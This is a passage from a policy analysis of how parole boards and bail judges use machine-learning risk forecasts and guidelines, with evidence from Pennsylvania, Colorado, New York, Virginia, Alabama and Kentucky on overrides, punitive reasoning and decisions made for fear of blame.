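One study of a parole board is more encouraging. *An impact assessment of machine learning risk forecasts on parole board decisions* (Berk, 2017) examined the Pennsylvania board's decisions and later rearrests when the board began using machine-learning forecasts. The forecasts classified each prisoner as likely to be arrested for a violent crime, likely to be arrested for something else, or unlikely to be arrested. The model weighted each kind of forecasting mistake by how serious board members judged it to be.

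Some forecasts arrived too late for the hearing, so Berk could compare hearings where members had the forecast with hearings where they didn't, in something close to a randomized experiment. The release rate was about the same, but the mix of people released was different. He also checked whether the trend in rearrests changed around the time the forecasts came into use. On balance, the evidence suggested fewer arrests for both violent and nonviolent crime.

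With the release rate unchanged, a fall in rearrests suggests that the board got better at choosing whom to release. That fits the evidence from New York that a board can choose much better without becoming stricter. But a comparison over time can also reflect other changes, and Berk acknowledges that a state criminal-justice reform may have had some influence. Learning about risk assessment may also have improved board members' decisions, independently of the forecasts for individual cases.

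The study therefore supports giving forecasts to a board that keeps its discretion, but it doesn't test whether the board's overrides made its decisions more accurate. The board might have done better by following the forecasts more often, or its remaining overrides might have been useful corrections. Finding out would require comparing the board's decisions when it has forecasts with decisions based on the forecasts alone.

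### When overrides help

Overrides most clearly improve accuracy when they correct errors in the data. A board member who sees that an applicant's file includes someone else's conviction should override the score or, better, have it recalculated. Board members can catch such errors without being especially good at predicting behaviour, but they need access to the original records and enough time to read them, both of which the Allegheny screeners had.

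Overrides can also help when the model leaves out a relevant fact. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Similarly, a parole board that knows an applicant has threatened to kill a witness has reason to override a low risk score that doesn't account for the threat.

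Most private information is weaker than that. Suppose an applicant has a 15% risk of failure and the board's release threshold is 33%. A new fact justifies denying him only if it raises the odds of failure from about 0.18 to 0.5, so it must be almost three times as common among people who fail as among people who succeed. A credible threat might meet that standard, but a vague answer about where he plans to live probably doesn't.

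A low-risk group can contain only so many people who are much riskier than their scores indicate. If 15% of a group would fail, at most 45% of its members can have a true risk of 33% or more, and only if nobody else in the group would fail. If the others would fail 10% of the time, the limit drops to about 21%. Colorado's board denied 74% of people with very low risk and low readiness. If denial is justified only when someone's true risk is at least 33%, then at least a quarter of this group would have to fail for all those denials to be justified, compared with about 15% of people in the lowest category of the state's risk scale. That is possible, since low readiness may signal extra risk, but it would mean the scores were too low for the group as a whole, not just for a few exceptional applicants.

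Finally, some people are better than others at judging when to override. Angelova and colleagues cite several examples from other fields that suggest the same. Managers who often overrode a hiring test made worse hires, and doctors who departed from a guideline on irregular heartbeat mostly did so without measurable justification. Yet doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know when an exception makes sense.

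Giving skilled people more freedom to override requires identifying them first. Confidence, experience and a low override rate are poor guides to skill. Even in the bail study, with thousands of outcomes, the estimates for individual judges were usually too noisy to identify the good ones reliably. Identifying skilled parole board members would be harder still, because a member who releases few people leaves few outcomes to judge her by.

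## Punishment and other aims that enter through overrides

If a board member denies parole because she thinks a man deserves more time in prison, his good behaviour after release doesn't prove her wrong, because she wasn't predicting how he would behave. When boards record their reasons, the records provide some evidence of how often such denials happen.

### What Colorado's board members wrote

Ford sorted the reasons board members gave for overrides in regular hearings in fiscal 2023 into seven groups for each direction. Members often gave several reasons, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

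| Subject of the reason | Harsh overrides (934) | Lenient overrides (151) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 83.6% | 47.0% |
| Treatment | 52.1% | 47.7% |
| Parole plan | 30.0% | 69.5% |
| Attitude | 28.6% | 41.7% |
| Time served, or a release date close at hand | 23.8% | 6.0% |
| Settling or succeeding in a community placement | 16.1% | 41.1% |
| Prison programmes | 13.4% | 36.4% |

Ford puts offence severity first when summarising the reasons for harsh overrides, but the published figures don't show how often members cited it. Ford counts the crime of conviction under "risk", along with high risk scores, bad behaviour in prison, failures on earlier parole and risky drug use. The time-served category also combines different reasons. Some members thought the crime called for more time, while others only noted that the mandatory release date was near.

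Ford also reports that 82.5% of the harsh overrides concerned people with low or very low risk. People at those two levels also received 82.5% of all release recommendations (1,622 of 1,967), so members overrode their recommendations at the same rate as everyone else's. Ford's "better candidates for release" accounted for 47.8% of the harsh overrides but 60% of the release recommendations, so members were less likely to override recommendations to release them than recommendations to release others.

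When members denied these better candidates, they cited risk in 354 of the 446 cases, or 79%, although the instrument had put all 446 people in its two lowest risk levels. Either the members saw danger that the instrument missed, or some of them were using the word "risk" to mean something else.

Members mostly based lenient overrides on what the applicant had done in prison or planned to do after release. They cited a good parole plan in 105 of the 151 cases and treatment in 72. But the recommendation already takes into account the member's own ratings of the plan and of progress in treatment. Unless the member is relying on details the ratings leave out, such as the number of hours of treatment, an override on these grounds gives the plan or treatment more weight than the matrix does. It then reflects a disagreement about weights rather than private information. The same is true of many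 harsh overrides that cite treatment or the plan.

### Denials in New York and Virginia

New York's commissioners are often more direct about the crime. *Toward a Fairer Parole Process*, a Vera Institute study by Heller, Green and colleagues (2021), covers 168 transcripts of hearings that ended in denial. Commissioners gave the original crime as the only reason in 60% of them, public safety as the only reason in 10%, and both in 30%. The applicant had a low COMPAS score for violence and arrest in 85% of the transcripts and a detailed release plan in 74%. One panel acknowledged a man's low scores but wrote that "these factors must be weighed against the magnitude of your crime."

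The transcripts cover 122 people, all serving life sentences, and came from an organisation that helps prisoners apply for parole. Heller and colleagues acknowledge that the sample isn't representative and probably overstates how often commissioners cite the crime. It also includes no releases, so it can't show whether commissioners talked about the crime less when they granted parole. The transcripts do show that commissioners sometimes deny parole for the crime alone and say so on the record.

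Virginia's parole board considered 2,609 people in 2025 and granted parole to 32, or 1.2%, according to its *Annual Consideration/Reason Statistics* (2025). In August and September it considered 360 people and released none. The top three reasons for denial were, in order, the serious nature of the offence, the concern that release would diminish the seriousness of the crime, and the view that the person should serve more of the sentence. An extensive criminal record, the first reason with an obvious link to future danger, ranked fourth. A low risk score ranked ninth among the reasons for granting parole.

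The board doesn't publish how often it gives each reason, so the first three might account for nearly every denial or only for the largest minority. One reason on the denial list is "No Interest in Parole", so some of the 2,577 people the board turned down hadn't wanted parole. The same phrases recur month after month, which suggests that members choose them from a standard list.

Stated reasons have other weaknesses as evidence. Colorado's board members gave 3,567 reasons for 934 harsh overrides, almost four each, and nobody can tell which one decided each case. Members have to explain only their overrides, so there is no record of how often they had the same worries about people they released as recommended. They also know that a court, a victim or a newspaper may read their reasons, so they will tend to choose wording that the law accepts, whatever their actual motives.

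### Telling punishment from a bad forecast

A better method is to look at what members do. Suppose 100 robbers and 100 burglars all have a risk score of 15%, and a board denies 80 of the robbers and 40 of the burglars. If only 15% of the denied robbers fail once they get out, accurate prediction can't explain the extra 40 denials. The members may still have wrongly believed that the robbers' scores were too low. Someone could test this by showing them the 15% failure rate. Members who had misjudged the risk should then release more robbers, while members who were punishing robbery should keep denying them as often as before.

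Gaes and Laskorunsky (2022), in *Factors Affecting Colorado Parole Release Decisions*, measured how long people in Colorado stayed in prison after they first became eligible for parole. They compared people with the same risk and readiness scores, prison record, age and criminal history, among other things, and left out those convicted of violent or sexual offences. Between 2012 and 2020, people in the least serious of five offence categories waited 149 days on average, and people in the most serious waited 380. The 231-day gap is about what three extra points on an eight-point risk score would add.

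Part of the gap is probably an artefact, because Gaes and Laskorunsky define seriousness by sentence length and these prisoners become eligible for parole halfway through their sentences. Someone with a one-year sentence can therefore wait at most six months, while someone with a six-year sentence can wait three years. A board that ignored seriousness and gave everyone the same odds at every hearing would still produce longer average waits for people with longer sentences. Comparing denial rates at a single hearing, among people with equal risk and equal time left, would avoid this problem.

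Laqueur and Copus compared rearrest rates by crime among the men whom New York's board paroled between 2012 and 2015, which helps show whether the crime that boards cite predicts failure. About 1% of those convicted of second-degree murder were arrested for a violent felony within three years, compared with almost 12% of those convicted of third-degree burglary. Rearrest rates were also low for other crimes that provoke strong feelings, such as manslaughter and sexual offences, and higher for possession of stolen property.

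These figures cover only men the board chose to release. If it released only the safest murderers, we can infer little about the others from the 1%. But in that case the board was holding murderers to a far stricter safety standard than burglars, which suggests it was weighing something besides the chance of a new violent crime. Laqueur and Copus think the board was at least partly pursuing retribution or protecting itself from political backlash, but they can't tell which, and they can't rule out that it was simply bad at judging risk.

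A count of violent arrests treats murder like any other violent felony, but the board may have cared most about preventing murder. Laqueur and Copus therefore also looked at murder arrests separately. Of the 4,168 men in their data who got parole, 21 were later arrested for murder. If the board had released the same number of men but chosen those with the lowest predicted risk of violence, among men whose records the researchers could see, there would have been 14. The numbers are small, but they don't support the idea that the board was accepting more arrests for other crimes in order to prevent murders.

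It is harder to tell when a reason phrased as danger is really about what a person deserves. One clue is whether the applicant could do anything about it. He can finish a treatment course or find somewhere to live, but he can't change a murder he committed in 1994. If only more years in prison would resolve a "public safety concern", it looks like punishment. The clue isn't conclusive, because risk does fall with age. In Heller and colleagues' sample, three quarters of the New York denials that cited public safety also cited the seriousness of the crime, and only 3% of the people concerned had a high score for violence and arrest.

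Remarks about attitude are the most ambiguous. One New York panel told an applicant, "[You] still come across as having an inflated opinion of yourself". A board member who writes that a man minimises his crime may mean that he is likely to do it again, or that someone so unrepentant hasn't earned his freedom, and she may not have separated the two.

### The case for weighing more than risk

The law often requires boards to consider punishment and other aims besides risk. Section 17-22.5-404 of the Colorado Revised Statutes makes the risk of a new offence the "central consideration" in parole, but it also requires the board to consider victims' statements and the aggravating or mitigating facts of the original case. Under Section 17-22.5-102.5, parole should further all the purposes of sentencing, which ordinarily include punishment. Wang found that the guidelines of six state boards mention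 whether release would diminish the seriousness of the crime. A member in one of those states who overrides a low score for that reason is following her board's guidelines.

Even an accurate risk score also can't measure how much punishment someone deserves. If risk alone decided, the New York figures would put most murderers ahead of most burglars in the queue for release. Many people would find that outrageous, and their objection wouldn't rest on a mistake about probabilities. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also list deterrence among the ordinary aims of sentencing, and a forecast of one man's behaviour doesn't show how his release would affect other people's behaviour.

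Punitive reasoning on parole boards isn't peculiar to American politics. *Parole as resentencing*, a study based on interviews with 20 chairs of Israeli parole boards, found three kinds of punitive reason: keeping up public confidence in criminal justice, keeping punishment in proportion to the crime, and condemning the crime again. The University of Cambridge describes research on parole for life prisoners in which Israeli victims could submit statements or appear before the board in serious cases. In India victims were usually absent, and board members often imagined a victim who would want the prisoner kept in prison. An imagined victim is a weak justification for punitive reasoning, since real victims may want something different.

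Finally, someone has to answer for the decision. A victim's family can ask a board member why she released the man who killed their daughter, and a governor can decline to reappoint her, but they can't hold a formula to account in these ways. This is a good argument for having a human decide, but it doesn't justify her deciding for reasons she doesn't disclose.

### The case against

The main objection is that the sentence has already priced the offence. Take two people in Colorado, and ignore any credits they earn in prison. One has a four-year sentence for theft and becomes eligible for parole halfway through, after two years. The other has a ten-year sentence for a violent crime, and the law makes him serve 75% of it first, or seven and a half years. Seriousness has already cost the second man five and a half more years than the first. The judge counted it when she chose the longer sentence,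 and the legislature counted it again when it set a later eligibility date for violence. If the board now keeps him for two more years because the crime was violent, it counts the same fact a third time. (The state's risk scale also uses a person's most serious crime as a predictor, so a member who cites the crime as a danger sign may be counting it twice there as well.)

Defenders of discretion can reply that a sentence of fifteen years to life is a range, and somebody has to choose a point in it. This is a fair reply, and it is strongest when the board has learned something the judge didn't know, such as a victim's lasting injuries. When the board cites only facts of the crime that the judge already had, it seems to add only a second opinion on the sentence. *Evaluation as the Proper Function of the Parole Board* (2013) notes that New York's courts have said the board's job is not to resentence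 people according to its members' personal judgments. It also reports that a federal challenge to the board's practice of denying parole because of the severity of the offence failed.

Board members also differ in the unwritten values they apply. One may think twelve years is enough for an armed robbery and another may want twenty, so an applicant's release can depend on which of them hears his case. The standard also drifts over time. After adjusting for changes in the prison population, Gaes and Laskorunsky found that the average wait after first eligibility for Colorado's general run of prisoners fell from almost a year in 2006 to about 150 days in 2020. Crowding and new laws may explain much of that drop, but the extra time people deserved for the same crimes surely didn't fall by more than half.

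Vague standards can hide bias, which is worse than inconsistency. In the same data for 2012 to 2020, Black prisoners waited 46 days longer than white prisoners with the same scores and offence category. Facts missing from the model may explain some or all of the gap. But if board members never have to say how much time a crime deserves, nobody can check whether they require more time from some people than from others.

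The most important objection for human oversight is that punishment described as risk escapes review. If a member writes that eight years is too little for a robbery, a legislator or a court can ask whether she is right and whether that is her decision to make. If she writes "public safety", she seems to be using expertise that outsiders lack, and they will tend to defer to it. The false label also makes the data misleading. A Colorado legislator who reads that 83.6% of harsh overrides involved risk might conclude that the instrument underestimates danger and ask for a stricter one, when the disagreement was about punishment.

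### Writing the values into the guideline

A middle course is to let punishment count but state openly how much. The US Parole Commission did this from the 1970s with a grid that had the severity of the offence on one side and a risk score on the other. Each cell gave a range of months to serve. *Philosophies and Decision Making in Parole Board Members* reports that guidelines often weigh time served and the seriousness of the offence alongside risk. Colorado's matrix, by contrast, has no axis for severity, so a member who thinks severity should count has to override it. *The Future of Parole in America* (2017) criticises boards for departing from advisory guidelines "all too often" because they think a prisoner hasn't served enough time as punishment.

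Suppose Colorado's guideline added six months after eligibility for the most serious crimes and nothing for the rest. It would then recommend releasing a low-risk man with a serious conviction in six months. A member who wanted to keep him for two years would have to override the guideline by eighteen months and justify the difference. After the six months, his punishment would be complete, and any further denial would need a reason based on the future. Part of today's override asymmetry would disappear because the guideline would already include the time some members now add themselves, and the remaining harsh overrides would be easier to interpret.

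People who think the sentence already settles the punishment will object that a written rule only makes the double counting official, and they are right. A legislature might also choose five years instead of six months, and the rule could then keep more people in prison than the board does now. Supporters of discretion will object, also correctly, that no table can capture how cruel a particular robbery was, which is the reason to keep a power to override.

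A written rule also would not stop a board member from writing "public safety" when she means that the man's sentence was too light. The later failure rates of the people she denied on that ground would still be the best check on her. But the debate over how much extra time a robbery deserves would take place in the legislature or at a public rule-making, before anyone knew whose case it would affect.

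## Blame for release failures and defensive decisions

When a parole board releases a man who then kills someone, reporters can name the victim, the killer and the officials who let him out. They can't write about the board's mistake when it denies parole to a man who would have stayed out of trouble, because nobody can identify him.

A board member therefore has a reason to deny parole that is unrelated to the applicant's risk. In the threshold formula, a modest amount of blame was enough to turn a release into a denial, but it is harder to show that blame has this effect on real boards.

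### How common defensive decisions are

A decision is defensive when someone thinks one option is best for the organisation or the people it serves, but chooses another to protect herself. A board member who believes an applicant is too dangerous isn't being defensive, even if she is wrong.

Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A.*, surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. On average, managers said 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. Four in five admitted to at least one such decision, and 17% said at least half were defensive. Artinger and colleagues think the true figures are higher, because people dislike admitting to defensive decisions and some bosses may not have passed the survey on to their staff. But the question began with a statement that defensive decisions are frequent, which may have pushed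 the answers up.

Managers reported more defensive decisions when their team reacted to a failure by looking for someone to blame. The third of managers who said that elected politicians directly influenced their work reported about as many defensive decisions as the rest, which is some evidence against the view that political appointment makes parole boards timid. However, these findings may not apply to parole boards, because the managers' examples were mostly about avoiding rows with colleagues or giving in to a superior, and few public managers make decisions that could lead to a murder.

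The survey shows only correlations. Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025), in *Coping with uncertainty*, then ran an experiment in which 315 managers responded to invented scenarios. Managers made more defensive decisions when team members couldn't safely admit mistakes and the leader also lacked authenticity, but an authentic leader offset the effect of the team's lack of safety.

Direct evidence about officials who control people's liberty comes mostly from judges. Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon found in *Accountability and Coercion* (2004) that Pennsylvania trial judges gave longer sentences as their next election approached. An election's date is unrelated to what a defendant did, so better information about defendants can't easily explain the change. The bail judges who became stricter after an unrelated defendant's arrest may also have feared blame, although they could have overestimated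 the danger instead.

### Alabama after the Guntersville killings

In November 2017, Alabama's board granted parole to Jimmy O'Neal Spencer, who had twice received a life sentence and had escaped from prison several times. He got out in January 2018. According to Alabama Daily News, he was supposed to stay in a Birmingham homeless shelter for six months but left after three weeks. He went to Guntersville, where he had several run-ins with the police, including one over an illegal gun, but nobody revoked his parole. That July he killed Martha Reliford, 65, Marie Martin, 74, and Martin's seven-year-old great-grandson, Colton Lee. He took about $600 in the robberies, according to the Associated Press' *Alabama jury convicts parolee in 2018 triple killing* (2022).

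State leaders publicly blamed the board. In October 2018, Governor Kay Ivey suspended early paroles for 75 days and replaced the board's chair. The next April, Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall said in a statement that the board had "recklessly and wrongfully paroled" Spencer. In May 2019, the state agreed to pay the victims' families $1 million, the most its law allows. A reform law that year let the governor appoint the director of the Bureau of Pardons and Paroles, the agency that works alongside the board. Leigh Gwathney became the board's chair the same year.

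The bureau's *June 2026 Monthly Statistical Report* (2026) gives the board's decisions for each fiscal year, which starts in October. It also covers pardons, which in Alabama mostly restore civil rights to people who are already out of prison.

| Fiscal year | Parole hearings | Grants | Parole grant rate | Pardon grant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 6,998 | 3,847 | 55% | 73% |
| 2018 | 6,993 | 3,730 | 53% | 80% |
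| 2019 | 4,446 | 1,368 | 31% | 79% |
| 2020 | 2,708 | 548 | 20% | 41% |
| 2021 | 4,232 | 648 | 15% | 27% |
| 2022 | 4,002 | 409 | 10% | 57% |
| 2023 | 3,791 | 312 | 8% | 59% |
| 2024 | 2,786 | 565 | 20% | 63% |
| 2025 | 2,562 | 589 | 23% | 67% |
| 2026 (to June) | 2,214 | 455 | 21% | 76% |

(Some news reports put the 2023 parole rate at 10%, which is the official figure for 2022.)

The board's guidelines still recommended parole in most cases. In May 2025 they did so in 79% of cases, but the board's decision matched the recommendation in only 22%, according to Alabama Political Reporter's *Alabama Bureau of Pardons and Paroles releases May statistics*. The board granted 33 of 187 applications that month, so even if all 33 people had been recommended for release, it must have denied at least 77% of those with that recommendation. Colorado's harsh override rate in 2023 was 47.5%.

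That minimum is safer to use than the bureau's conformance rates, which contain errors. In the *September 2025 Monthly Statistical Report* (2025), for example, ten applicants had made no reasonable effort to complete their prison programmes. The guidelines recommended denying parole to eight of them and the board denied it to all ten, so the conformance rate was 80%, but the report gives 0%.

### How the board came to agree with its guidelines

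By 2024, legislators were criticizing the board for releasing too few people. At an oversight meeting that autumn, Representative Chris England pointed out the board was about two years late in revising its guidelines. Gwathney said she didn't know who had written the existing ones or why. Bills to increase oversight of the board and expand it from three members to five failed in 2025, but Senator Clyde Chambliss got an amendment into the state budget that made part of the board's funding depend on new guidelines. Alabama Daily News' *Alabama's parole grant rate dips to lowest level in nearly two years* reports that the board published a draft shortly after the budget became law.

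In July 2025 Ivey replaced Gwathney with Hal Nash, a former chief corrections deputy in a sheriff's office, and the board adopted the new guidelines the same week. Hrynkiw explains in *Ala. parole board accepts new guidelines, will allow inmates to submit videos* that higher scores count against the applicant. The old guidelines recommended release for scores up to 7, while the new ones do so only up to 5 and treat 6 to 8 as neutral. The new guidelines also add more points for the original crime, including four for any sexual offence or any felony that injured someone.

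The change cut the share of cases in which the guidelines favoured release from 79% in fiscal 2025 to 13% in the first nine months of fiscal 2026. The agreement rate rose from 29% to 87%, while the board's grant rate fell only from 23% to 21%. England had objected to the draft for this reason, telling the Alabama Political Reporter, "We shouldn't be creating guidelines to increase our conformance rate."

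The board still rejects suggestions to release more readily than suggestions to deny. The bureau's *February 2026 Monthly Statistical Report* (2026) implies a harsh override rate of 49% and a lenient override rate of 7%. In June the rates were 31% and 6%, though the guidelines suggested release for only about 22 people that month.

The board granted 560 of 2,752 applications (20.3%) in the eleven months to August 2026, according to ALPRP's *Alabama Corrections Data & Accountability* (2026), an unofficial dashboard that uses the bureau's reports. After the legislature amended the parole statutes in April 2026, the board adopted another version of the guidelines, which took effect on 1 October, according to its *Certification of Administrative Rules* (2026). Agreement rates under that version will not be comparable with earlier ones.

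Blame for denials is less specific than blame for releases. Legislators could criticise the 8% grant rate, but they couldn't point to a particular person the board should have released. A board can respond to criticism of a rate by changing how it calculates the rate, but it can't respond that way to criticism over the killing of three people in Guntersville.

### Testing the other explanations for Alabama's fall

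Cam Ward, the bureau's director, blames a changed caseload. He told Alabama Daily News in 2025 that sentencing reforms had kept the easiest cases out of prison, so the grant rate would never return to 50%, and that 28% to 30% was probably about right. As a state senator, Ward had sponsored the 2019 reform bill. His explanation could account for some of the drop from 53%, but not for a rate of 8%, which is far below his own estimate, or for the rate more than doubling in a single year afterwards.

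Approval rates fell among similar applicants too. The bureau's *Yearly Totals Parole Decision Outcomes & Guideline Conformance* (2020) compares fiscal 2019 with the following year up to July. The board approved 35% of low-risk applicants in the first period and 19% in the second. The approval rate fell from 39% to 25% for moderate-risk applicants and from 21% to 12% for high-risk applicants. It rose only for the small very-high-risk group, from 12% to 16%. The approval rate for people convicted of non-violent crimes fell from 47% to 26%.

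The first drop, between fiscal 2018 and 2019, is harder to interpret. The board made 2,362 fewer grants, but it also held 2,547 fewer hearings, and denials fell slightly. If the early hearings that Ivey suspended were mainly for promising applicants, cancelling them would have lowered the grant rate even if the board judged everyone else as before. That would still be a reaction to the Guntersville killings, but no count of overrides would include it, because the board doesn't deny applicants whose hearings are cancelled.

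Fewer hearings can't fully explain the later fall in grants. Between 2019 and 2023, annual hearings fell by 655 and annual grants by 1,056. Even if every missing hearing would have ended in release, 401 of the lost grants would remain unexplained.

New information explains little of it either. Spencer was one of 3,730 people to whom the board granted parole that year, so his crimes hardly changed the best estimate of how often parolees kill. They did reveal specific mistakes. The board had released a man with two life sentences and a history of escapes, and nobody sent him back when he left the shelter. A board member learning from those mistakes would look harder at people with similar records and want parolees supervised better, but would have little reason to approve fewer low-risk people with non-violent convictions.

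New members probably mattered more. Pardons offer a rough test of whether the board became harsher in general or only about release, because the same board decides them but a pardon seldom releases anyone from prison. In 2019, the parole rate fell by 22 points while the pardon rate stayed at 79%. The pardon rate fell sharply in 2020 and 2021, after Gwathney's appointment, which suggests that the new board was harsher in general. But in 2022 and 2023 it approved most pardons again while its parole rate fell to the lowest in the series. This looks more like a particular reluctance to let people out of prison than general harshness. That reluctance is consistent with fear of blame, but also with sincere worry about new crimes.

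It is unclear why the grant rate rose after the change of chair in 2025. The board granted 18.1% of applications in June and 32.4% in its first two hearings after Nash's appointment, neither of which he attended, according to the Alabama Political Reporter (2025). The remaining members may have voted differently because the governor had signalled that she wanted more releases, or they may have voted as they always had, without Gwathney there to vote against release. By December 2025, with Nash in the chair, the rate had fallen to 15%.

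Blame can also affect parole decisions through appointments. A governor who fears another case like Spencer's can choose board members who will deny parole out of conviction and don't need to fear blame themselves. In July 2026, Ivey appointed a 25-year veteran of the federal firearms agency to the board. If the appointee turns out to be strict, her votes may be sincere even if political caution influenced Ivey's choice.

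Sincere caution is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. At a 2022 hearing where the board denied parole to Spencer, who was awaiting trial, Gwathney called 2019 "a pivotal year" and added, "We heard from all elected leadership in this state." Her remarks show that she knew what politicians wanted, but she may well have agreed with them.

In fiscal 2025 the members approved 26% of low-risk applicants and 25% of moderate-risk ones, although they should have favoured the safest applicants if they had only become more cautious about risk. They approved 34% of people with non-violent convictions and 11% of those with violent ones. *Parole applicants' low-risk status has little effect on outcomes* (Holmes, 2026) reports an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) analysis which found that opposition at the hearing sharply reduced an applicant's chances. According to Public News Service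 (2023), an earlier ACLU report found that the attorney general's office opposed parole in three of every four hearings.

A member who feared headlines would worry most about people with violent convictions and cases in which the attorney general had objected, but so would a member who wanted to punish violence or trusted the attorney general's judgment. The punishment prisoners deserved didn't change in 2018, so the wish to punish can't explain the timing on its own. Political pressure, both on existing members and through new ones, seems the best explanation for most of the fall, with Ward's caseload changes contributing some of it. It remains unknown how much of that pressure produced defensive rather than sincere decisions.

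Boards can depart from their guidelines without a Spencer case. Wang found that West Virginia's board also grants parole far less often than its guidelines recommend.

### Massachusetts, Connecticut and Victoria

On 26 December 2010, Domenic Cinelli, whom the Massachusetts board had paroled from a life sentence, killed a police officer during a robbery in Woburn. Five board members who had voted to release him resigned under pressure from Governor Deval Patrick, who then appointed a prosecutor as chair. Parole grants fell sharply in 2011. Every later member knew what had happened to the five, but we can't tell from the grant rate how much of the fall was due to the blame and how much to the new members, because both came within weeks of each other.

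In July 2007, two men on parole for burglary killed a mother and her two daughters in their home in Cheshire, Connecticut. That September, after another parolee's crime, Governor Jodi Rell stopped parole for all violent offenders, whatever their files contained, and she didn't lift the ban until January 2008. The prison population reached a record of nearly 19,900 in February. The parole board had not seen the transcript of an earlier sentencing at which a judge called one of the Cheshire killers a "cold, calculating predator". Connecticut then required the board to obtain such records, which was a sensible way to address a real gap in its information.

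In the Australian state of Victoria, Adrian Bayley raped and murdered Jill Meagher in September 2012 while on parole for earlier rapes. The parole board had left him in the community after a new conviction for assault. Ian Callinan, a retired High Court judge, criticised the board in a 2013 review. The state made community safety the paramount consideration in parole decisions and added a second stage of review for serious violent and sexual offenders. The number of people on parole roughly halved within a few years. Because the law now required the board to be more cautious, a member who denied more people could have been following the law.

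These cases are well known partly because officials reacted so strongly. To learn how boards usually respond, we would also have to count the killings by parolees after which grant rates stayed the same. Blame can also lead boards to release more people, as it may have done in New York, where new appointments and a higher release rate followed critical press coverage in 2016.

### When officials review only the grants

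Some systems add to the pressure by giving a politician the power to challenge releases. California's voters amended the state constitution in 1988 to let the governor review parole decisions for people convicted of murder. Governors can review denials as well, but they have used the power to reverse grants. Gray Davis, governor from 1999 to 2003, reversed nearly all the grants that reached him. Jerry Brown, who took office in 2011, let most grants stand, although a 2008 state supreme court ruling had made reversals harder to defend.

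In England and Wales, the Parole Board decided in 2017 to release John Worboys, a taxi driver who had drugged and assaulted women in his cab. After a public outcry, two victims persuaded the High Court to quash the decision, and the board's chair resigned when the justice secretary told him to go. A procedure introduced in 2019 lets either the prisoner or the justice secretary ask the board to reconsider a decision. The Victims and Prisoners Act 2024 provides for the justice secretary to refer a case to a court, which can decide it again, when the board decides to release someone convicted of murder, rape or some other grave crimes. The Act provides no such referral when the board refuses release, though the prisoner can still seek judicial review.

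Suppose a board grants 20 of 100 applications, and a reviewer reverses the five grants that look riskiest. If two of those five people would have failed, the reviewer prevents two release failures and adds three unneeded denials. Suppose also that 40 of the 80 people the board denied would have succeeded. The reviewer doesn't receive their files, so however skilled she is, she can't find them and can only reduce the number of releases.

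The governor's final say could make board members either more or less willing to grant parole. A member may feel freer to grant it because the governor will share the blame if the release goes wrong. But a member who dislikes public reversals can avoid them completely by denying parole.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The competing explanations predict different patterns after a notorious crime.

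| Explanation | What a board's records should show |
|---|---|
| Changed caseload | Grant rates stay the same among applicants with similar scores, crimes and prison records |
| New members | Members who were already on the board vote as they did before |
| New information | Denials rise mainly for people who resemble the offender, and those people later fail more often than their scores predict |
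| Sincere caution | Denials rise with an applicant's risk, whether or not a failure would make news |
| Fear of blame | Among people with the same risk, denials rise most where a failure would bring the most criticism |

The last pattern is hard to distinguish from a desire to punish, because the crimes that bring the most criticism are often the ones people most want to punish. To separate the two, researchers would need an event that changes a board member's exposure to blame without changing the applicants. The end of a member's term might work, as elections did in the study of Pennsylvania judges. Robbers do not become more dangerous or more deserving of punishment in the months before the governor decides whether to reappoint her, so if she denies more of them parole in that period, it would suggest that she fears blame. A murder committed by a parolee in a neighbouring state might also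 work, if it gets heavy local coverage but provides no information about the board's own applicants.

A board could also test for defensive decisions directly. Each member would privately record the decision she thought was right, and the board would then choose at random whether to publish her name with her vote. If members voted to release less often when their names were public, while their private judgments stayed the same, the difference would be defensive by definition. Such studies need each member's votes, but Alabama's monthly reports give only the board's totals.

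## When overseers accept a recommendation and when they resist it

If board members fear blame, whether they follow a guideline should depend on which decision it recommends. The hypothesis is that overseers accept advice that is safe for them to follow and resist advice that exposes them to blame. Which advice is safe depends on which kind of error they would be blamed for.

| Error that brings blame | What the machine advises | Predicted response |
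|---|---|---|
| Releasing someone who then fails | Deny or detain | Accept |
| Releasing someone who then fails | Release | Resist, unless the advice takes enough of the blame |
| Denying someone who would have succeeded | Release | Accept |
| Denying someone who would have succeeded | Deny or detain | Resist, unless the advice takes enough of the blame |

When overseers are blamed mainly for failures after release, advice to detain is easy to follow. Detaining the person avoids such a failure, and if an overseer ignored the advice and the person failed, critics could say she had been warned. Following advice to release exposes her to a failure, but she can share the blame for it with whoever wrote the recommendation.

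Suppose a board member gives a weight of 1 to an unneeded denial, 2 to a failure after release, and another 2 to the blame for that failure. She will release a man only if his risk of failure is below 20%. If a recommendation to release halves the blame, her threshold rises to 25%. She will then release a man whose risk is 22% but still deny one whose risk is 30%, even if the guideline recommends releasing everyone with a risk up to 33%.

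So almost any rate of accepting release advice could fit the hypothesis, depending on how much the advice protects the overseer from blame. Better tests measure how decisions change when the advice or the overseer's exposure to blame changes but the cases stay much the same.

### Kentucky adds a recommendation to a score

Kentucky's bail judges could already get a defendant's risk score when a new law added recommendations to it. Within a day of an arrest, a pretrial officer would phone a judge to describe the case, and could also mention whether a 24-point checklist rated the defendant low, moderate or high risk. From June 2011, the law recommended release without money bail for all low- and moderate-risk defendants, and made no recommendation for high-risk ones. A judge could still require money bail by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

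In about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013 studied in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%, relative to high-risk defendants, even though the checklist didn't change. The paper points out that the law should have had no effect if judges had treated the recommendations only as information about risk.

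Some of that rise may have come from the scores, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. To estimate how often judges had used it before the law, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The change in label affected judges' decisions about 80% as much before the law as after it, which suggests that they had been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. Correcting for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient bail by 30% to 40% for defendants just below the high-risk line.

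Albright also looked at people facing misdemeanour charges who had no convictions, pending cases or missed court dates. Any judge could see that they were low risk, yet the rate of lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points for them too.

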